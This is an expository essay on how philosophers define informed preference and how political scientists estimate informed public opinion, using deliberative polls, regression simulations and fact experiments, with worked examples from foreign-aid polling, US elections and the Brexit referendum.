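# Measuring What People Would Think If They Were Better Informed: Deliberative Polls and Simulated Informed Opinion

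## What does it mean to ask what people would want if they knew more?

Informed opinion is the opinion people hold after learning more about an issue, or the opinion researchers estimate they would hold if they did. Philosophers have long used an extreme version of this idea, in which a person knows everything relevant to a choice, to say what is good for someone or what is morally right. Political scientists try to measure a more modest version, using surveys, statistical models and organised discussions among ordinary citizens.

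Suppose a woman believes that US foreign aid takes up a quarter of the federal budget, thinks a tenth would be enough, and so tells a pollster that the country spends too much on it. The true share is about 1%, so by her own standard the country spends far too little. She told the pollster otherwise because she had the number wrong, not because she dislikes aid.

Many Americans are in roughly her position. In a 2025 poll by KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, 86% of adults overestimated the share spent on aid, and the average guess was 26%. At first 58% said that the US spent too much on aid; after hearing the 1% figure, 34% did. CIDRAP's *KFF poll reveals support for USAID, misconceptions on aid for global health* reports that the poll sampled 1,322 adults and that, after the correction, 50% of Republicans and 39% of independents said the US spent too much. The woman's wish for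 a tenth is realistic too. IGC (2026), an institute at Florida State University, notes in a brief on decades of such surveys that Americans propose spending far more on aid than the country does.

It is less clear how much of the fall in the KFF poll came from learning the number itself. KFF reports a before-and-after comparison rather than a randomised one, so some people may have changed their answer because they sensed they were expected to. A third of the public still thought 1% was too much, which need not be a mistake, since someone can object to any amount of foreign aid.

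### What a fully informed self would advise

In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton carefully formulates the question of what people would want if they knew more. He imagines an actual person, A, and an idealized version of him, A+. A+ has complete and vivid knowledge of A's constitution, history and circumstances and of the laws of nature. He also has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and makes no errors in reasoning from ends to means. A's full-information preference is what A+ would want A to want, or to pursue, if A+ were to find himself back in A's actual position.

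The phrase "for themselves as they are" matters because A+'s wants for himself may not suit A. A+ has no use for further information, for instance, since he already has all of it, while A may need some badly. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids, but he might still want Lonnie to drink them. Lonnie-Plus takes Lonnie's tastes into account, so the idealisation does not replace them with a doctor's. On Railton's account, the facts about Lonnie's body and situation also make the fluids good for him. The wish of Lonnie-Plus only indicates this, much as a thermometer reading indicates a fever without causing it.

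Other philosophers have idealised differently. In his 1979 theory, Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, without the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language or rewards. Sennett explains and criticises this theory in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. In Roderick Firth's 1952 theory, an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it, meaning someone who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, treats this as perhaps the best-known ideal observer theory.

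Opinions about policy fall somewhere between judgments about one's own good and judgments about what is morally right. A view on foreign aid, for example, is seldom only about one's own good. Railton extends his analysis of a person's good to morality. He holds that the right arrangement is the one people would rationally approve under full and vivid information if everyone's interests counted equally. Survey respondents are not told to count everyone's interests equally, so a researcher who asks what they would want if they knew more usually cannot tell whether they are answering about their own interests or about what is right. Philosophers also have not settled whether the analysis works for a single person. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that it can hardly achieve all its goals.

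The idea remains attractive partly because it offers a way to judge changes of opinion. Suppose that support for foreign aid falls by ten points in a year. If it fell because of a false rumour about the budget, it would recover once people learned the correct figure, and the fall looks like drift. If it fell because auditors showed that a large programme had failed, the change came from more knowledge and looks like an improvement. Two people who disagree about how much aid is right can both accept this test. Railton explains why the idea should also matter to the person whose opinion is in question. People typically doubt a desire because they suspect that they know too little, or have not thought well about what they know. Learning that their better-informed selves would reject the desire strengthens the doubt, even if the desire persists. Doctors already rely on something similar when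 they treat an incapacitated patient as that patient would have chosen. Keren, in *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent*, traces this analogy in arguments for consulting the hypothetical informed public.

People learn things a piece at a time, which complicates the test because partial knowledge can mislead. Lonnie might learn that milk is mostly water and want it more, then learn what it would do to his stomach. Further knowledge may undo a change that some knowledge would produce. Railton partly concedes this in a footnote. He suggests that we can often say how a person's wants would shift if one belief changed, and that a long series of such small changes might lead all the way to A+, provided that their order makes no difference in the end. He calls that proviso a big "if".

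Researchers cannot observe A+, because nobody has all the relevant facts, and a researcher who somehow supplied them would no longer have the original person to question. Railton adds that giving people the information and the capacities may disturb their psychology and so change the wants the researcher hoped to observe. Ordinary polls have a mild form of the same problem, since asking people about their preferences tends to affect their answers.

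Kawall replies to this kind of worry, at least for ideal observers, that we can predict what someone would think without occupying their standpoint, just as we can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation. This is fair, but a biologist can check predictions about bats by observing them, and we have no ideal observer to observe. Kawall's better argument is that in many ordinary cases the relevant information is within human reach, so a well-informed person of good character is a usable guide. That seems plausible for the size of the aid budget, but much less so for whether a country should give up its currency, for example, because the facts that matter most to that decision lie decades ahead.

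### Why political scientists took up the question

Political scientists came to this question because they were worried about their own surveys. In 1964 Philip Converse examined how people's answers changed when interviewers asked them the same questions every two years. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) reports that the answers came close to what one would expect if a small group never changed its mind and a much larger group answered at random. Converse called the random answers non-attitudes. For a time, other scholars blamed the questions instead, since even firm opinions are hard to measure. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, who designed the first deliberative poll and so have some stake in the matter, think evidence of how little people know has largely ended that dispute. Depending on the issue and the wording, roughly half of American respondents either say they don't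 know where the two main parties stand or place the Republicans to the left of the Democrats.

Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, reports that groups such as high-school dropouts, poor people and people in rural areas typically know less about politics than the college-educated, the affluent and city dwellers. In the simulations by the political scientist Scott Althaus on which Ahlstrom-Vij draws, more knowledge would also change the opinions of the less informed groups most. An ordinary poll may therefore come closer to what affluent people would want if they were better informed than to what poor people would.

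According to the literature on low-information rationality, none of this does much harm. Luskin and colleagues distinguish two claims, made by different authors. The stronger is that shortcuts lead most people to the opinions they would hold if they were well informed. A voter who has read nothing about a pensions bill may know that a trade union she trusts opposes it, and that may be enough. The weaker is that many individuals get it wrong, but their errors cancel out. Suppose 1,000 people would split 600 to 400 in favour of a policy if they were well informed. If 100 of the natural supporters mistakenly oppose it and 100 of the natural opponents mistakenly support it, a poll will still show 600 to 400.

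Mistakes cancel out only if equal numbers of people err in each direction, and random guessing doesn't guarantee that. Suppose that half of the 1,000 know nothing and toss a coin. The informed half contributes 300 supporters and the coin-tossers about 250, so the poll finds 55% in favour instead of 60%. Random error shrinks the majority but doesn't reverse it. Errors that lean one way can reverse it, and errors about foreign aid do lean one way. According to IGC, every major demographic and political group substantially overestimates the cost.

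Randomised evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) used survey experiments and conventional surveys to study ignorance of specific facts, such as the trend in the crime rate and the share of the budget spent on foreign aid. He concluded that this ignorance leads many Americans to hold political views they would not otherwise hold. Information may be especially likely to change opinions on foreign aid, though, because whether people think spending is too high depends so heavily on one number. By contrast, telling Americans the true size of the immigrant population has not changed their attitudes towards immigrants. Ignorance thus seems to do more harm on some issues than on others, and measuring that harm on any particular issue requires an estimate of what informed opinion would be.

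### Four measurable stand-ins

Researchers cannot observe what people would think if they knew more, so they have used four methods to approximate it. Filtering uses questions demanding enough that more people answer "don't know", and counts only the remaining answers. A statistical simulation keeps all respondents and uses survey data to predict how each would answer with the highest measured level of knowledge and all other characteristics unchanged. In a fact experiment, a random half of the respondents read or hear specific facts before they answer, and the researcher compares the two halves' answers. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample before and after its members read balanced briefing materials, talk in moderated small groups and question experts.

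These procedures do quite different things to a person.

| Method | Facts | Reasons | Time | Company | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | None added | None added | None added | None added | Every remaining respondent; only the make-up of the sample changes |
| Statistical simulation | A top score on a knowledge quiz, in the model only | Whatever usually goes with such a score | Years of following politics, by implication | Whatever usually goes with such a score | Income, religion, party and other background |
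| Fact experiment | One or a few | None, if the wording is neutral | Minutes | None | Values, habits of thought and most other beliefs |
| Deliberative poll | Many, on the chosen issue | Arguments for and against | A few days, after weeks of anticipation | Fellow citizens, moderators, experts, politicians | Circumstances of life and much long-built political knowledge |

A fact experiment answers the narrowest question, but it gives the clearest answer. It adds only one fact to what people know, far short of the full information Railton imagines. Because chance decides who gets the fact, a difference between the two halves is hard to attribute to anything else. The wording has to stay neutral, however. Citizen Digital's *A year after USAID shutdown, Americans still back foreign development aid* describes a 2026 poll for the Rockefeller Foundation in which support for aid rose from 54% to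 70% after voters heard the 1% figure together with an account of what aid had accomplished. Because the poll combined facts with advocacy, its result can't be used to work out how much each contributed.

A deliberative poll is designed to change more than what people know. Luskin and colleagues expect participants to become more interested, think harder and learn more, and they accept that any of the three may change opinions. Participants also spend time with one another and with experts and politicians whose standing alone might sway them, an influence that Brandt's definition was meant to exclude. Althaus raises a different objection, which Ahlstrom-Vij takes up, that a few days of good information do not make a person informed. Someone who has followed politics for years has knowledge and ways of thinking that shape how they understand each new fact, and a weekend cannot supply these.

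Simulation tries to estimate what that long-informed person would think, but it does so by comparing different people, without informing anyone. Althaus and Ahlstrom-Vij call a simulated respondent "fully informed" if the model assigns them a perfect quiz score, and Ahlstrom-Vij says explicitly that such a person is better off than the rest of us but not flawless. "Better informed" is the safer description, though even that needs some care, since Gilens found that measures of general political knowledge do not adequately capture the effect of facts about a particular policy. For example, a respondent can know who the Speaker of the House is and still think that foreign aid takes a quarter of the budget.

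Filtering is the easiest of the four methods to carry out and the easiest to criticize. A filter that invites people to say "don't know" removes those who are unsure but keeps those who are confidently wrong. A more serious problem, which Ahlstrom-Vij again takes from Althaus, is that the people removed come disproportionately from particular social groups, whose needs and values may differ from those of the people who remain.

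A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort a poll. Suppose a town has 50 affluent and 50 poor residents, and is considering a proposal to subsidise rents. If everyone understood the proposal, 30% of the affluent and 80% of the poor would support it, which makes 55 supporters out of 100. A filter that counts only people who already understand the proposal lets through 40 affluent residents and 10 poor ones. Of these, 12 of the affluent and 8 of the poor are in favour, so the filtered poll shows 40% support, even though a majority of the town would support the proposal if everyone understood it.

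Weighting each group by its share of the town's population can correct the estimate. The poor make up half the town, so counting the informed poor residents as half brings the estimate back to 55%. This works only if the ten poor residents who passed the filter think as the other forty would if they knew more. Statistical simulation relies on a more detailed version of the same assumption.

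## How do statistical simulations estimate informed opinion, and what do they find?

In the town with the rent subsidy, ten poor residents who understood the proposal stood in for forty who did not. Statistical simulation works the same way, but real respondents differ in education, age, religion, party and many other ways besides income, and no survey is large enough to include a well-informed person with the same background for each of them. Researchers therefore fit a regression model, an equation that estimates how people's answers vary with their knowledge and background together.

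### From a quiz to a prediction

The method needs a survey in which the same people give their opinions, describe their backgrounds and take a short political quiz. American quizzes typically include questions about which party controls the House of Representatives and what office a named politician holds. The number of correct answers determines each respondent's knowledge score, K, which here runs from 0 for no correct answers to 1 for a perfect score.

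The researcher then fits an equation of this form to the answers:

logit P(support) = a + bK + cX + d(K × X)

P(support) is the probability that a respondent supports the policy. Its logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), which is 0 when support and opposition are equally likely and rises as support becomes more likely. X stands for one characteristic of the respondent's background. Real models include many, each with its own c and d. In this model, b is the effect of knowledge on people whose X is 0, c is the difference that background makes among people who know nothing, and d is how much the effect of knowledge changes with background.

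To simulate informed opinion, the researcher raises every respondent's K to 1, leaves X unchanged and uses the equation to calculate each person's new probability of support. The average of these probabilities is the simulated level of support, and the difference between it and the level in the survey is the information effect.

Suppose that 1,000 people belong to two groups.

| | People | Share in support | Supporters |
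|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, well informed | 150 | 70% | 105 |
| Group A, not well informed | 450 | 40% | 180 |
| Group B, well informed | 300 | 40% | 120 |
| Group B, not well informed | 100 | 50% | 50 |

An ordinary poll finds 455 supporters, or 45.5%. A poll that counts only the 450 well-informed people finds 225 supporters, or 50%, but two-thirds of those people come from Group B, which makes up only two-fifths of the population. The simulation includes everyone, giving all 600 members of Group A a 70% chance of supporting the policy and all 400 members of Group B a 40% chance, so it predicts 420 + 160 = 580 supporters, or 58%. The information effect is the 12.5-point difference between the simulation and the ordinary poll, which is enough to change minority support into majority support.

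The equation gives the same answer. Let X be 1 in Group A and 0 in Group B, and let K be 1 for the well informed and 0 for everyone else. The best-fitting coefficients are a = 0, b = −0.405, c = −0.405 and d = 1.658. At K = 1, the logit for Group B is a + b = −0.405, which corresponds to 40% support. For Group A, it is a + b + c + d ≈ 0.85, which corresponds to 70%.

The simulated result depends heavily on the term K × X, which statisticians call an interaction. Without it, knowledge would have to shift the logit by the same amount in both groups. The best-fitting equation of that kind puts support among the well informed at 58.2% in Group A and 45.9% in Group B, for a simulated total of about 53%. The Group B figure is higher than the 42.5% that an ordinary poll would find there, even though the group's well-informed members like the policy less than its other members do. If the researcher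 also drops X, the equation gives everyone the average opinion of the well informed, which is again 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan, explaining the method on Econlib in 2008, offers a more realistic example of an interaction, in which knowledge perhaps makes rich people more favourable to the market and poor people more favourable to government.

The political scientist Larry Bartels combined the same elements differently in his 1996 article on American presidential elections. He estimated one set of coefficients for a "fully informed" voter and another for an "uninformed" one, and treated each real voter as a weighted average of the two. For K he used the interviewer's rating of how much the respondent seemed to know, converted into five scores from 0.05 (very low) to 0.95 (very high). For a voter with a score of 0.8, each coefficient is 80% of the fully informed value plus 20% of the uninformed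 value.

In the notation above, the uninformed equation is a + cX and the fully informed one is (a + b) + (c + d)X. Multiplying the first by 1 − K and the second by K, then adding them, gives a + bK + cX + d(K × X), so the two versions are the same model. (Bartels used probit instead of logit, which converts the sum into a probability with a slightly different curve.) The equations are averaged before that conversion, so a member of Group A with a K of 0.5 has a logit halfway between those for 40% and 70%, which makes the probability of support just over 55%. The top rating in Bartels's data is 0.95, so nobody in it is fully informed even by his own measure, and his informed electorate extends the trend slightly past the best-informed voters he had.

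We can't learn from these simulations what a particular person would think. The simulation gives every member of Group A a 70% chance of support without identifying the 30% who would still object. Caplan suggests that whatever such a model fails to explain about people's choices may be largely preferences peculiar to each person. He thinks these matter less in politics than in shopping, because everyone has to live with the same policy and only the overall distribution of opinion counts. This is a fair defence of using simulations to correct polls, but it also means that they estimate something quite different from Railton's full-information preference, which belongs to one person and reflects everything about him.

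### What a quiz score stands for

American researchers measure political knowledge largely with methods from Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, whose 1996 book also used simulations of this kind. They found that people who know a lot about one area of politics usually know a lot about others. The choice of questions therefore matters less than one might expect, and scales with as few as five questions perform about as well as longer ones. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that scores on the short scales also correlate with interviewers' ratings and with how much people take part in politics.

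The political scientist Arthur Lupia objects that such quizzes are elitist. He asks what an ordinary citizen gains from knowing the name of the Chief Justice, and argues that the questions reflect the worldview of academics, journalists and political insiders. Ahlstrom-Vij (2023), in *Political Knowledge*, replies that Lupia confuses testing people with educating them. Nobody needs to know that the House of Commons has more than 100 members in order to vote well, but whether someone knows it probably indicates whether they follow politics. Similarly, a medical sign can help diagnose a condition without being necessary or sufficient for it.

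The reply works against the charge that the questions are trivial, but it is weaker against the charge of elitism. Ahlstrom-Vij cites the higher scores of privileged people as one piece of evidence that the quizzes measure a real political resource, since privileged people would score higher if knowledge were a resource. But they would also score higher if the questions merely covered what privileged people talk about. A quiz may also leave out what people learn from going hungry or suffering racism. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that the model holds income and race constant, and so keeps the experience that comes with them. That seems partly right, but the poor people who score highest may have had different lives from the poor people they represent in the model.

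*Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (Althaus 2003) treats simulated preferences as a guide to people's political interests. It also includes the political theorist Jane Mansbridge's definition of those interests as what people would prefer if they had perfect information and could first live out the consequences of each choice. Answering 18 out of 18 questions correctly does not give someone that experience.

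### How better-informed electorates would vote

Bartels tested both defences of ill-informed voters, that shortcuts make up for their lack of information and that their mistakes cancel out. He used the National Election Study surveys for the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 to predict how each voter would have voted if informed, based on the choices of better-informed voters with similar social and demographic characteristics.

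Both defences failed. The probability that a voter would choose a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points, on average, from the simulated probability for the same voter if fully informed. Many of these differences offset one another across the electorate, but sitting presidents still did almost five points better, and Democratic candidates almost two points better, than they would have if voters had been fully informed. In *How smart is the American voter?*, written for a general audience in 2008, Bartels described voters' actual choices as about halfway between the choices they would have made if fully informed and the toss of a coin.

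However, the winner would have been the same in all six elections, even without the incumbent's advantage of almost five points. This is partly because Richard Nixon in 1972 and Ronald Reagan in 1984 won re-election by landslides, while the sitting presidents in 1976, 1980 and 1992 lost despite their advantage. No sitting president ran in 1988. An election that an incumbent narrowly won might well have come out differently.

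Simulations of elections elsewhere have found more changes of outcome, and Ahlstrom-Vij summarises several of them. André Blais and colleagues simulated six Canadian elections and found an average information effect of 2.3 points across parties and elections, which would probably have changed the outcome of one election. Henrik Oscarsson simulated the six Swedish elections between 1985 and 2002. Better-informed voters would have given the parties of the right an average net gain of 2.7 points, which would probably have changed the outcome twice. Yosef Bhatti modelled European Parliament elections in Denmark, Finland and Sweden and found an average effect of 3.5 points, but in two cases a party's simulated support differed from its actual support by more than ten points.

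These average effects are no larger than the one Bartels found for incumbents, so the size of the shifts can't be the whole explanation. Canada had three or four significant parties in these elections and Sweden had eight. Kasper Hansen, who studied two Danish elections, argues that a voter who learns more in a multiparty system can switch to any of several parties, while an American voter can only switch to the other party or stay put. In Hansen's simulations, the same coalition would have governed Denmark both times, but with a different balance of power within it. In one of the elections, doubling voters' knowledge would have nearly doubled support for the Conservatives.

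All of these studies hold the choice of parties and candidates fixed. If voters had been better informed at earlier elections too, parties would have had reason to change what they offered, so the simulated voters would have faced different choices. Ahlstrom-Vij notes that simulations have almost entirely left this out. The estimates therefore apply to a single election in which voters suddenly know more and politicians have had no time to react.

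### How opinions on policy would change

Votes combine judgments about many issues, and party loyalty can keep a person's vote the same even when their opinions change. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), Scott Althaus simulated opinions separately from votes, using policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies. He concluded that the public's modest knowledge, combined with differences in knowledge between groups, can seriously distort measures of collective opinion. On some issues the public looks more progressive than it would if everyone were equally well informed, and on others more conservative.

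His 2003 book extends the analysis. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that, across all the questions, simulated collective opinion differed from measured opinion by an average of 6.5 percentage points. The average difference for individuals was 12.8 points, so about half of the individual change canceled out in the total. This happens when people move in opposite directions. In the worked example, more knowledge raises the probability of support by 30 points for 450 people in Group A and lowers it by 10 points for 100 people in Group B. Across all 1,000 people, the average individual change is 14.5 points, but the net change is 12.5.

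The average size of the individual changes was fairly similar across subjects: 15.7 points on fiscal questions, 14.6 on abortion, 14.1 on welfare, 13.9 on the environment, 13.8 on health care, 12.3 on gay rights and 12.1 on equality. Abortion's high rank is surprising. Americans hear about it constantly and many regard it as a matter of basic conviction, so one would expect well-informed and ill-informed people of similar backgrounds to agree more about abortion than about taxes.

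A shift of 6.5 points matters most when the public is closely divided. It would raise support for a policy from 45% to 51.5%, but a policy with 30% support would remain unpopular. Althaus found that shifts large enough to change the apparent majority or plurality happened "quite frequently". The correction changed which side the public favored on nearly half of the questions he classed as being about governance.

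Caplan applied the idea to beliefs about the economy, with a much more demanding standard than a civics quiz. In his 2007 book he compared the public with economists who held doctorates, and estimated what ordinary people would believe if they had an economist's training but kept their own income and other characteristics. Ahlstrom-Vij describes Caplan's effects as comparable to those that Althaus found. Using economists as the standard also assumes that they are right. Michael Gordon, a reader who replied to Caplan on Econlib, points out that economists disagree about much of macroeconomics. He also argues that workers who have lost their jobs to imports may oppose free trade, the policy on which economists come closest to unanimity, without being ignorant or irrational.

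### Britain's referendum, simulated twice

The most recent applications concern the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on European Union membership, in which 48.1% voted to remain. Ahlstrom-Vij's 2022 article used the British Election Study's 2017 face-to-face survey, which included six questions testing political knowledge. Of the 2,194 respondents, 1,467 had answered everything the model required. Reported support for Remain was 49.4%. When he set everyone's knowledge score to the maximum in the model and kept all else unchanged, estimated support rose to 54.5%.

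That model assumes that everyone would vote. When Ahlstrom-Vij added abstention as a third option, the simulated share for Remain was 55% and the proportion voting rose from 87% to 93%. So the result does not depend on assuming full turnout.

It depends rather more on which characteristics the model holds constant. Holding none constant would give everybody the same average shift, as in the version of the worked example without X. Holding everything constant, attitudes included, would leave knowledge with nothing to change. Ahlstrom-Vij included party identity and trade union membership along with ordinary demographic facts, on the ground that they belong to a person's political self. He then tried two alternatives:

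| Characteristics held constant | Simulated support for Remain | Information effect |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, party identity and union membership | 54.5% | 5.1 points |
| Demographics only | 55.7% | 6.3 points |
| Demographics, party identity, union membership and authoritarianism | 51.9% | 2.5 points |

All three models give Remain a majority, but adding a measure of authoritarian attitudes halves the estimated effect of knowledge. Ahlstrom-Vij prefers to leave the measure out. He accepts that a disposition towards authoritarianism is probably innate, but argues that circumstances, perhaps including becoming informed early in life, decide whether it develops. If so, holding authoritarianism constant removes part of knowledge's effect. If authoritarianism instead keeps people from learning about politics and also makes them favour Leave, the smaller estimate is more accurate. He suggests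 averaging the results of several reasonable models. That is sensible for small differences in specification, but it can't settle whether knowledge affects authoritarianism or the other way round.

Ahlstrom-Vij's later article uses a much larger survey, the British Election Study's online panel of March 2019, with 30,842 respondents. Four of its six true-or-false questions formed a consistent scale. He also estimated from each person's background how likely they were to get a perfect score, and gave more weight to people whose score was unusual for their background, such as a well-informed person from a group with few well-informed members.

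The same weighting can be applied to the example of the two groups. A quarter of Group A is well informed, so each of its 150 well-informed members gets a weight of 4, and together they count as 600 people. Three-quarters of Group B is well informed, so each of its 300 well-informed members gets a weight of 4/3, and together they count as 400. Support in the reweighted group is 58%, the same as the regression estimate. Ahlstrom-Vij combined weights and regression so that both could help correct for the unequal spread of knowledge.

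He found an effect of 4.3 points towards Remain, close to the earlier estimate. It rose to 6.54 points when he refitted the model without 431 respondents whose votes it had predicted especially badly. Leaving out the people who least fit a pattern tends to make the pattern look stronger, so 4.3 is the safer figure. Both figures estimate how far the sample would move. They don't show precisely how the country would have voted, since the refitted figures imply that about 52% of these respondents had reported voting Remain to begin with.

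### Why mistakes do not cancel out

The idea that a large public can be wiser than its members has a mathematical basis in the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. Suppose that 1,001 people vote independently on a question with a right answer, and each has a 55% chance of getting it right. The majority will then be right about 99.9% of the time. If each voter instead has a 45% chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 99.9% of the time. Adding voters averages out random errors, but it doesn't remove a tendency that voters share, whether toward the right answer or the wrong one.

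Ill-informed people often share tendencies, on foreign aid and on other subjects. For example, voters who know little about either presidential candidate have usually heard of the president. Bartels suggested that people are reluctant to support someone unfamiliar, which would help incumbents in every election.

Political knowledge is also unequally distributed. Althaus divided respondents to the 1992 American National Election Study into quarters by how many of 18 factual questions they answered correctly. The best-informed quarter averaged 15.6 correct answers and the worst-informed quarter 2.5. In the top quarter, 96% placed the Republicans to the right of the Democrats, compared with 12% in the bottom quarter. Delli Carpini and Keeter found that people who know more are disproportionately white, educated, older and male. Most people have little reason to learn about politics, because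 it takes time and rarely benefits them personally.

To separate the two problems in the worked example, suppose that the same number of people were well informed but they were spread evenly, making up 45% of each group. Group A would then have 270 well-informed members and Group B 180. With the same percentages in favour as in the table, an ordinary poll would find 50.3% support, and the gap between this and informed opinion would shrink from 12.5 points to 7.7. Unequal knowledge therefore accounts for nearly five points of the original gap. The rest remains because the ill-informed members of Group A mostly oppose a policy that most of them would support if they knew more.

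Some psychologists and political scientists argue that quizzes exaggerate the problem. They say people adjust their opinions when they come across a fact and then forget the fact, so someone with an informed opinion may still fail a quiz. Althaus replies that the evidence for this, and for the success of shortcuts, comes almost entirely from experiments on a few issues at particular moments. Hardly anyone had checked whether large numbers of people reach the opinions they would hold if they knew more.

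Simulation can test whether people with low scores had absorbed the relevant facts and forgotten them, or had found a reliable shortcut. If so, they should answer much as high scorers of the same background do, and the coefficients b and d and the information effect would all be close to zero. Oscarsson makes the same prediction about the theory of shortcuts, but his Swedish results go against it, as do those of Bartels and Althaus. High and low scorers hold different opinions even when their backgrounds are similar, at least in the characteristics that the surveys record.

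## Is it knowledge that makes informed people's opinions differ?

Surveys record income, religion and region, but they rarely record whether a respondent's parents argued about politics at dinner. Someone from such a family will probably do better on a political quiz, and may also have picked up the family's opinions. Quiz scores and opinions would then be correlated even if knowing more had no effect on opinion. A characteristic like this, which affects both knowledge and opinion, is a confounder. A simulation that doesn't adjust for it assigns everyone the views of the type of person who follows politics, rather than the views they would hold if they knew more.

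Factors other than upbringing could also explain why informed people's opinions differ. Curious people may both read more and prefer different policies. People who follow the news hear more from party leaders, and may adopt the leaders' positions along with the facts. Opinions can also affect what people learn, as when someone finds out which party controls the House because they care about abortion.

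Genes may matter too. Kalmoe and Johnson (2021) used data on Minnesota twins to estimate heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that genetic differences account for. For social and political conservatism, they estimated it at 57% in the whole sample, 74% in the best-informed fifth and 29% in the bottom half. They also describe political sophistication as heritable, so it is unlikely to vary independently of a person's other traits. But they still give knowledge a causal role, suggesting that sophistication lets people's predispositions develop into opinions. If so, people who became better informed would move in different directions, each towards what they were already inclined to think.

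Some of Scott Althaus's results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Econlib's *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ* quotes the political scientist Robert Erikson, who remains unconvinced by the simulations. He notes that Althaus's informed electorate favours markets more and government services less, yet also supports taxation more. Information also shifts views on redistribution to the right, most of all among the poor. Poor people who learn more about economic policy may come to doubt that redistribution helps them, or the few poor people with top scores may be unusual because they are on their way out of poverty or have spent their lives among the affluent. The simulation would give the same result in either case.

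### How much of the gap must be causal?

In the example of 1,000 people, 70% of the 150 well-informed members of Group A supported the policy, compared with 40% of the other 450. Suppose that upbringing alone explains this difference. However much they know, 80% of people from political families support the policy, and 30% of everyone else do. If 120 of the 150 well-informed members come from political families, but only 90 of the other 450 do, there will be 105 supporters among the well informed and 180 among the rest, exactly as in the original table. In that case, teaching the 450 everything in the quiz would not change anyone's opinion of the policy.

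The truth is probably somewhere between this case and the one the simulation assumes, in which knowledge explains the whole gap. Let *f* be the fraction of each gap that knowledge causes. Informing the 450 people in Group A would raise their support by 30*f* points, which adds 135*f* supporters. Informing the 100 less informed people in Group B would lower theirs by 10*f* points, which removes 10*f*. The total is 455 + 125*f* supporters out of 1,000, so

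support = 45.5 + 12.5*f* per cent.

The policy wins a majority only if *f*, the fraction of each gap that knowledge causes, exceeds 0.36. If knowledge causes half of each gap, support is just under 52%. If it causes a quarter, the policy still loses, with about 49%. The fraction may differ between the groups, but Group A's matters far more because so many of its members are ill informed. Even if knowledge caused none of the gap in Group B, it would have to cause a third of the gap in Group A to produce a majority.

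The fraction can also exceed 1. Suppose knowledge raises support for the policy, but the well-informed members of Group A came mostly from families hostile to it. Their upbringing would offset part of the effect of their knowledge, and the simulation would understate that effect. Critics usually assume that confounding inflates estimates of information effects, which is likely but not guaranteed.

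The same calculation gives a rough idea of how far to trust the simulations of Britain's 2016 referendum. Remain won 48.1% of the vote, 1.9 points short of half. In the main model of Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's 2022 article, the information effect was 5.1 points. If that effect applied to the whole electorate, a better-informed country would have voted to remain as long as at least 37% of the effect was causal. With his smaller estimate of 2.5 points, which held authoritarian attitudes constant, at least 76% would have to be causal.

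Even if the estimated effect of quiz scores were purely causal, it might not be the effect that matters for a particular policy. Sekhon's *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies* reports an estimated reliability of 0.78 for interviewers' ratings and 0.89 for a special 27-question quiz, where 1 would mean no random error. But even a reliable measure of general knowledge doesn't help much when nearly everyone, including top scorers, gets the same figure wrong, as with foreign aid.

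The simulation also has to predict opinions at a level of knowledge that few people reach. In the 1992 American survey, the worst-informed quarter of respondents averaged 2.5 correct answers out of 18, so the simulation raises their scores by about 15. Perhaps hardly anyone with a similar background scored that high. If ten people in a group did, and eight of them support the policy, the estimate of 80% has a standard error of nearly 13 percentage points. A regression reduces this uncertainty by using data from other groups and other scores, but it requires an assumption about how opinion changes with knowledge. In the usual model, each additional correct answer changes the log-odds of support by the same amount, whether it is the third or the eighteenth.

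### What happens when researchers follow the same voters

Sekhon first repeated Larry Bartels's analysis of presidential elections with a method that gives less weight to voters whose choices the model predicts very badly, and the information effects disappeared. Ahlstrom-Vij's estimate for the referendum had gone up when he left out the voters his model predicted worst, so including such voters doesn't always change the result in the same direction. Still, Bartels's finding depends on them, which is worrying.

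The effects also disappeared under ordinary estimation when Sekhon added party loyalty, ideology and their interactions to the model. This is weaker evidence against the effects than it seems, because Bartels had left party and ideology out on the grounds that they might result from information, and Sekhon accepts that this was reasonable. Holding authoritarianism constant in the referendum simulations raised the same problem. With a single survey, a researcher can't tell whether a characteristic came before or after the knowledge.

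Sekhon addressed this problem with panel surveys, which interview the same people more than once. Using American panels from 1972–76, 1980 and 1992–96, he compared voters whose level of information changed with similar voters whose level did not. He matched each voter who changed with one who did not but who had the same party loyalty, the same earlier vote and nearly the same estimated probability of changing (the propensity score). He estimated that probability from answers to all the multiple-choice questions in the first interview. After matching, the two groups looked similar on most of several hundred characteristics. Because party loyalty was measured before the change in information, it could not be a consequence of that change.

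In the 1980 panel, voters whose information rating changed between January and June were 11 points more likely than their matches to have changed their voting intention by September. In the 1990s panel, where the change in information had taken two years, the difference was 34 points. By election day there was no detectable difference in any of the panels.

Ronald Reagan's 1980 campaign shows how this could happen. The share of respondents who could say where he stood on defence spending rose from 60% in January to 80% in September. People who had learned his positions on five issues were about 19 points more likely than their matches to have moved to him by September. By November the others had caught up. Sekhon suggests that campaigns in established democracies give inattentive people enough cues to vote as attentive people do. In Mexico's 2000 election, which ended the world's longest-lasting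 one-party regime, the differences persisted to election day. He attributes this to Mexico's weaker parties, interest groups and other sources of cues, but one election is weak evidence for that explanation.

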